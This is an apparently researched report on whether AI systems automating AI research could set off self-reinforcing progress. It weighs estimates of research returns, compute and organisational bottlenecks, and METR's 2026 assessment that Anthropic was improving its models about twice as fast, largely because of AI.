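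The better estimates of r come from Epoch AI, which summarised them in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* For computer vision, Epoch AI measured research input by the number of researchers in the field and reached a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas are 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on the same research and concludes that r may be high enough for runaway growth in software, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

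Forethought raises these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because they leave out improvements made after the main training run and entirely new abilities, each of which might double r. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had more and more chips for experiments while software was improving, and some of that progress may have depended on the extra chips.

The adjustments matter more than the data. Halving the computer vision estimate of 1.4 to allow for fixed hardware, with no upward adjustment, gives an r of 0.7, which means progress slows down. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under fixed hardware therefore depends heavily on its judgement about gains that nobody has measured well.

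### How much progress in a year?

Forethought also calculates doubling times for different values of r, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes a month. It sets a = 1 and varies b, so its doubling times differ slightly from those above. At r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even though r is below 1, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. That equals a year and a half of progress if effective compute grows tenfold annually. At r = 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would take less than three months if r never fell.

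Davidson and Houlden (2025) later turned this approach into a probability forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They ran their model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling and r. They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

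The ceiling on software improvement is the weakest part of the forecast. Davidson estimated it by asking various people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and he calls the results especially speculative. In the discussion of the paper, he accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Lifland and colleagues used a simpler model of his for their November 2026 forecasts. It gives about a year until superintelligence, but only if software alone can sustain the acceleration.

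### Later estimates

Newer estimates haven't settled whether r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend well below 1, one as low as 0.38. They also list serious problems with the data. For example, they measured research input by counting people who had published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields.

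Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the averages of these estimates, a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from the recent doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast. This calculation doesn't include any initial speed-up from full automation. If that speed-up cut the first doubling to a month, as in Forethought's example, all nine would take less than four months.

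Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure, with r equal to 1. They assume that better methods triple training efficiency each year and that research staff and experimental computing power also triple, so the two growth rates are equal. But they also list several other estimates of the gain from better methods, and the answer depends entirely on which one is used.

| Yearly gain from better methods | What the estimate covers | r if research input triples each year |
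|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The first two rows are based on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that methods such as the transformer help large models much more than small ones. If much of the measured progress came from using a few such methods on ever more chips, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports this possibility and adds that most of the progress may have come from better data. It also produced the highest estimate in the table, and argues that some earlier analyses of an explosion used overly conservative figures.

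Existing estimates of r are based on how much computation it takes to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether research improves efficiency equally for both. Better training can also produce more capable AI, and one brilliant researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones can't, so r could be higher than estimated.

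Even a good measurement of r would answer only part of the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds that extra research work must also be able to make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

### How close is AI to the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to the threshold today, before full automation. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because, as METR (2026) explains, some people use it for any feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. They instead ask when AI would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", in which it keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

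Their condition for self-reinforcing progress multiplies r by two other quantities: how much AI's abilities rise when methods improve, and how much research effort rises when those abilities do. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If r = 1, those 6.5 points would also have to multiply research effort by about 2.7 to meet the condition, or roughly 15% per point.

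Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% per point, well short of 15%. The real figure is probably lower, because engineers tend to overestimate the benefit and engineering is only part of research.

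The average of 9% per point may understate the recent benefit. If most of the benefit came from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point there, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has probably been rising. The threshold also depends on r. At r = 2.1, the highest value in the table, it falls to about 7% per point, which is below even the 9% average. METR's researchers therefore write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

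However, crossing the threshold would not necessarily bring AGI, because the condition includes only the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, because AI can quickly check whether a change to an algorithm works.

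## What could keep the feedback from running away?

Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would need chips for their experiments and some way to tell whether their ideas had worked. Constraints like these could slow the feedback or stop it. Other obstacles would let the feedback continue inside AI companies but delay its effects on everyone else.

### Computation for experiments

The growth equation treats research as a single input, but AI research combines labour with computation. If the number of chips is fixed, the benefit of extra AI labour depends on how well labour can replace computation, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

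Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and computation K have equal weight, the research they produce together is

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas rule, R = √(L × K), and at σ = 0.5 it becomes R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K). The table starts from L = K = 1 and increases only labour.

| Labour | Research at σ = 2.58 | Research at σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Research at σ = 0.5 | Research at σ = 0 |
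|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No change |
| 100 times | 35 times | 10 times | 1.98 times | No change |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times | No change |

Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, doubling the AI workforce raises research by a factor of only √2. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips, the returns to research, r, would then have to be above 2 rather than 1. Most estimates of r in the previous section are below 2.

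If σ is below 1, the speed of research has a ceiling however many AIs work on it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that runaway growth would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. But the ceiling may be high. At σ = 0.8, unlimited labour would make research 16 times as fast, which could fit many years of progress into one before the feedback faded.

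The best reply is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. Forethought points out that past improvements in algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments that the same chips could run, labour and computation would in effect grow together, and the threshold would return to r = 1.

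This reply works only if small experiments are good enough to test new ideas. Some improvements show their value only in large models, as the corrected scaling rule of 2022 did. If researchers have to test ideas near the size of the best current model, better algorithms don't make testing easier, because companies use them to build more capable models and the tests have to grow to match.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computation became cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computation directly, they got an elasticity of 2.58. This means that if pay rose by 10% relative to the price of computation, companies used about 28% more computation per researcher. At that value, labour and computation would replace each other easily.

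When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best model, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The two results differ because the largest models grew so fast. Computation became much cheaper, but a full-size experiment needed so much more of it that the price of the experiment rose faster than pay.

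Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computation the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the computation used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computation as its final training runs. The elasticity wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but it would if the true ratio shifted over the years. The higher estimate also falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computation differently.

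Both of them also worked on Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive and offers no new estimate. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computation, or asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. If managers said that doubling the researchers alone would help nearly as much as doubling both, computation would not be much of a bottleneck. Another model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines when AI can replace human researchers but leaves the role of computation in experiments to future work.

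If the number of chips is fixed, a shortage of computation is therefore the limit most likely to stop the feedback, though nobody yet knows whether it would. If σ is well above 1, the shortage would only slow progress somewhat.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is still far too weak to run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

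He draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which the feedback runs away if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by more than 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, which would make the feedback more than half as strong as it needs to be. But that estimate treats the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported as a fourfold gain in research effort, although labour is only one input to research.

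Comparing the two rules for combining labour and computation shows how much this matters. All rows of the table below assume r = 1 and spread the gain over the same 16 points of the index.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | How labour and computation combine | Gain in research effort | Gain per point | How much stronger the feedback would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Only labour matters | 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
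| 4 times | Cobb-Douglas | 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | σ = 0.5 | 1.6 times | 3% | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | σ = 0.5 | 1.3 times | 2% | 8.6 times |

Naam's range is plausible if AI has made researchers two to four times as productive but a shortage of computation holds back their experiments. If labour can easily replace computation, his range looks too pessimistic.

According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also cites OpenAI data as evidence that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. He adds that research has diminishing returns, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computation.

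The most important assumption is that the feedback will stay about as weak as it has been. An average over past models is a poor guide to the next ones if each further point of ability helps research more than the last, which Cunningham and colleagues think is likely. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

He also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. His claim no longer holds for Anthropic unless the most cautious reading of the data is right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.1 times under some analyses of the benchmarks.

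Naam's larger claim holds up better, because progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. Suppose AI has made research 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated. If that gain is spread over 16 points of the index, it comes to about 3.4% per point, which would leave the feedback between four and five times too weak to sustain itself. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, it would be about 7% per point, and the feedback would be a little over two times too weak. The November measurements therefore suggest a gap at the low end of Naam's range or below it.

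The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view in November. According to Smith's summary, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more research spending than the last. These rising costs slow the feedback, but they stop it from sustaining itself only if they grow faster than AI's contribution.

### Work that is hard to check

AI improves fastest at tasks where it can practise thousands of times and a computer can check every answer. If much of AI research isn't like that, AI might automate the easy parts and then stall.

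Patel responds to this worry by comparing AI research with mathematics. He argues that a system can make progress in both by trying a huge number of possibilities and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

Toby Ord objects in his essay *Mathematics is more than proof* that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions of its own. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. That shows how far AI can get on questions people have already posed, but an AI directing its own research for years would need to pose good ones itself.

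Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, makes a similar objection about AI research. Someone has to choose the score that a system improves, and a poor choice rewards tricks instead of real ability. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that researchers already have good measures. The most basic is how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He adds that good methods tend to work far beyond the tasks researchers first test them on. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it later proved just as useful for writing and generating images.

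Patel's answer is convincing for improvements to the initial training on text, where researchers have used the prediction score as a guide for years. It is weaker for continual learning or good judgement on a long project. A test of whether an AI gets better at a job over six months takes six months, unless a shorter test predicts the result. AI also did badly at designing such tests when METR tried it.

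Data raises a similar problem, because a model needs examples of good work in each field. Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. Most of the gains came from better methods for filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in other fields, so AI could probably take it over.

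Later training depends more on outside experts. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how data companies hire experts, such as a specialist in cross-border company buyouts, to build realistic tasks and write the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these tasks. This makes hard-to-check work checkable one profession at a time, and AI is starting to help, for example by interviewing the experts.

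Hard-to-check work is therefore more likely to slow the feedback than to stop it, and it could delay AGI more than it delays the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might keep finding more efficient algorithms while contributing little to the major advances that would let it learn quickly in new settings. They add that this could change suddenly if an AI built to raise benchmark scores discovered a method that learns from few examples and keeps learning while in use. Narrow progress would then become broad progress.

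### Chips and training time

AI can improve its software without new chips, so a chip shortage doesn't directly stop this feedback. But the number of AI chips in the world has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and much of the past software progress may have depended on that growth.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose a model's ability equals its training computation multiplied by the quality of its methods, but quality counts only up to the level of the computation. With 100 units of computation, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. At that point, even a brilliant automated laboratory would need more chips to improve the model further.

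They also give the best reply to this example, which is that researchers may have found methods that need ever more computation because they expected to have it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that work better on the chips they had. Nobody has tested how well that search would go, because the supply has never stopped growing.

Several things could slow the growth of computation. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies may also run out of money to invest if AI doesn't raise economic output fast enough. Better AI would have the opposite effect by bringing in revenue to pay for more chips, but this second kind of feedback is slower because it requires building factories and power stations.

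Training runs that last three months or more also limit how fast the feedback can accelerate, but they don't stop it. Forethought argues that more efficient methods can shorten the runs. After three doublings of efficiency, a company could repeat a 90-day run in about 11 days, though it couldn't also use those gains to train a more capable model. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, which takes less time.

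METR researchers who worked on the Cunningham paper reviewed most of these bottlenecks in July and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. According to Lorica, METR's November assessment also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### The pace of people and organisations

Rapid progress inside AI companies might still change the rest of the world slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities will. They call advanced AI transformative and are founding a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and the prospects for recursive self-improvement.

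Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, recounts a medical example from Kapoor and his co-authors, in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, instant discovery shortens the process only from 12 years to eight. Kapoor and his co-authors would therefore ask whether the trials could be redesigned.

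Evidence from businesses supports them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

But an AI company can use AI in its own research before hospitals or banks change. Slow organisations therefore mainly delay the effects of the feedback, though they could also slow the feedback itself if customers adopted AI so slowly that AI companies couldn't afford more chips. The delay might shrink if AI became good enough to start new organisations, rather than relying on old ones to adapt, but the new organisations would still need people to volunteer for trials and governments to approve the results.

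This limit has little effect on when a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist, but a large effect on when AI will transform the economy.

### Deliberate slowing

Companies or governments could also choose to slow AI development. Smith reports that almost every AI safety discussion he comes across in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow or pause progress. AP (2026) reported METR's findings in November and presented them alongside these calls for a slowdown.

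Many forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Forethought's analysis, for example, describes what would happen if companies kept pursuing short-term interests and society didn't restrain them. Forethought published it partly in the hope that people would change course. If they do slow down and the predicted event never happens, the forecast can still be correct, because its condition wasn't met.

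The overall probability of reaching a milestone by a given date depends partly on the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 without intervention, a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules it out by then lowers the overall probability to 40%.

A temporary pause would only delay the feedback, and could have less effect than expected if researchers kept collecting ideas to use afterward. A lasting ban could stop the feedback, but only if it covered every company and country able to continue. The main obstacle is competition, since a company that slows down alone may lose its lead.

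Forethought notes that most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips or the size of training runs. If software improved quickly enough, a developer could build a much more capable model without exceeding a limit on computation, so regulators would also need to monitor companies' research and the models they use internally.

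## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there and concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Other measurements also suggest that AI is helping a great deal, though they cover different things, such as lines of code, money spent on AI agents and the share of research that AI leads.

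### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment, which ran from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

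METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | New rate compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
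| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the 95% interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. An index like this has no natural unit, so that assumption determines whether ten points at the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten in the middle. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

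METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a comparison that includes other developers' models would not accurately measure Anthropic's real progress. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

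The overall judgement also drew on interviews and internal data that the public can't see. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed with it. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, because the benchmarks consist mainly of tasks with clear, gradable answers. Even if AI is improving twice as fast at these tasks, it may not be improving twice as fast at running long, open-ended projects.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did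 not agree on the figure.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what Anthropic had removed. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

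The missing evidence includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Seeing all the evidence would not have settled the matter, since METR writes that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the speed-up comes from AI and what could stop it, the two points that matter most for self-reinforcing progress.

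Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust that judgement. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### From a doubling to a tenfold gain in labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues from the assessment that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

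Cotra reasons that progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods, and that AI researchers mainly improve the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computation still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

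Better methods need both labour and computation for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight under the Cobb-Douglas rule, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the gain may now be about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

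The result depends heavily on how large the overall speed-up is. The table uses Cotra's second step and assumes that methods and training computation previously contributed equally.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in methods | Gain in labour needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
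| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. The gain in labour needed at first is less than threefold at the low end of that range and 25-fold at the high end.

The last step, from a range of four to nine to a single figure of ten, is even less certain. Suppose methods normally improve threefold a year, and ideas get harder to find in proportion to the progress already made (r = 1). If methods improve twice as fast as usual for six months, they end up 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Keeping up that pace then takes 1.7 times as much research input and three times as much labour, so a fourfold gain in labour has to become twelvefold. If methods improve three times as fast, the initial ninefold gain has to become 81-fold.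 Cotra's figure of ten therefore fits the lower end of her range much better than the upper end.

She also assumes that Anthropic's computation for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely, because when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computation to test them. If Anthropic had three times as much computation for experiments as its old trend predicted, a threefold gain in labour, rather than a ninefold one, would be enough to make methods improve three times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such growth cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

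Anthropic might not have bought the extra computation without better AI, so whether it counts as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition. But Anthropic still has to pay for it, so it can't be part of a feedback loop that runs on better software alone.

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a May 2026 review, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

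AI has improved enormously since then, and the developers in that experiment had little practice with it. Still, the match between ten and twelve is weak confirmation, because one figure is a rough calculation that could have come out several times higher or lower and the other comes from an informal poll.

### Counting code

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors are adding more code to its products and research systems. Compared with the 2021–2024 average, each contributor merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second.

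METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with that, their total output would grow by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under the Cobb-Douglas rule.

This estimate hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for a researcher's other work, such as thinking and talking to colleagues. The table shows what must be true in each case for code output to rise eightfold.

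| Can code substitute for other work? | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they can use and turn to that other work, so only a huge speed-up in coding could explain the eightfold rise. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the rise. The two effects nearly cancel out.

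The quality of the code matters more. AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same result. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code with AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure for this effect, leaves 4.4. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain in a researcher's output falls to about twofold. People may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing one experiment, or coding more because it has become fun. But AI probably helps with other parts of research too, and Kwa settles on about 2.5 times.

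Kwa converts a researcher's output into the speed of research using a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computation 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in output makes research 1.77 times as fast. If better methods previously supplied half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast.

This is far below Cotra's estimate for only a few months later. AI's help may have grown very quickly over the summer, or AI may be helping research a lot in ways other than coding. If neither is true, the overall pace probably hasn't doubled, or extra computation and other causes explain more of the rise than METR thinks.

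### Code at OpenAI

Epoch AI measured something similar at OpenAI, using the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It studied 41 core contributors between April 2025 and June 2026. For every change they merged, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then added up each person's estimated hours for each day. A total above 24 hours means someone merged more in a day than an unaided engineer could have produced working around the clock.

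| Quarter | Code merged per day by each Anthropic contributor (2021–2024 = 1) | Codex: days with at least 12 hours of work | Codex: days with at least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | – | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | – | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first row covers only 101 working days, so its higher figures may be partly due to chance. After that, the share of days above 24 hours rose about eightfold in half a year, although three-quarters of all days were still below 12 hours.

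Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built something simpler or left it out rather than spend 30 hours writing the same code by hand. The estimates also varied across the three AI judges, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest. This affects the exact percentages more than the trend, since all three ranked the changes by size in a similar order.

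### Who leads the research

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much their research depends on AI. Patel reports that Anthropic found Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use were spending about $1,000 a day on internal coding agents at the beginning of the summer and more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

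OpenAI's figure measures a cost. It suggests the company expects a large benefit, since $7,000 a day comes to about $1.75 million over 250 working days. But it covers only the heaviest users, and some of the money could go to unnecessary experiments.

Anthropic's figure is more relevant to the feedback loop, because it measures how much of the work AI directs. But it doesn't directly show how much faster research has become. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude clearly does help with the rest, so the real gain could be much larger. The share rose at least 26-fold in six months, but it can't keep growing at that rate, since another fourfold rise would put it above 100%. The work that people still lead is also probably the hardest to hand over.

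Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish this share, along with figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor the numbers from inside the company, but for now it assesses itself.

### Anthropic's threshold

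Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI research by AI be a plausible cause.

In April 2026, Anthropic described its progress as well short of such a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk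 of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

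Anthropic therefore accepted that the threshold applied without saying that AI had already doubled its pace. Acting on an expected speed-up makes sense for a safety rule, because later precautions may come too late. The statement adds little to METR's estimate as evidence about the present, but it does show that Anthropic, which has the fullest data, considers a doubling close enough to plan for.

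### One advance, many small ones, or a threshold?

If Anthropic's speed-up came from a single discovery, that would support the argument that one small breakthrough could set off self-reinforcing progress. The clearest candidate is Claude Mythos, a larger family of models that Anthropic's staff began using in early 2026. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models can see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A jump alone can't explain the scores of the unreleased models, which continue to rise faster than the old trend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Even then, part of the jump may have come from building a larger model rather than from a discovery.

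In November the blogger nostalgebraist suggested instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that reasoning training alone might explain the faster progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company had one doubling, so Anthropic may just have got the full benefit of reasoning training a year later. Hardly anyone credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough.

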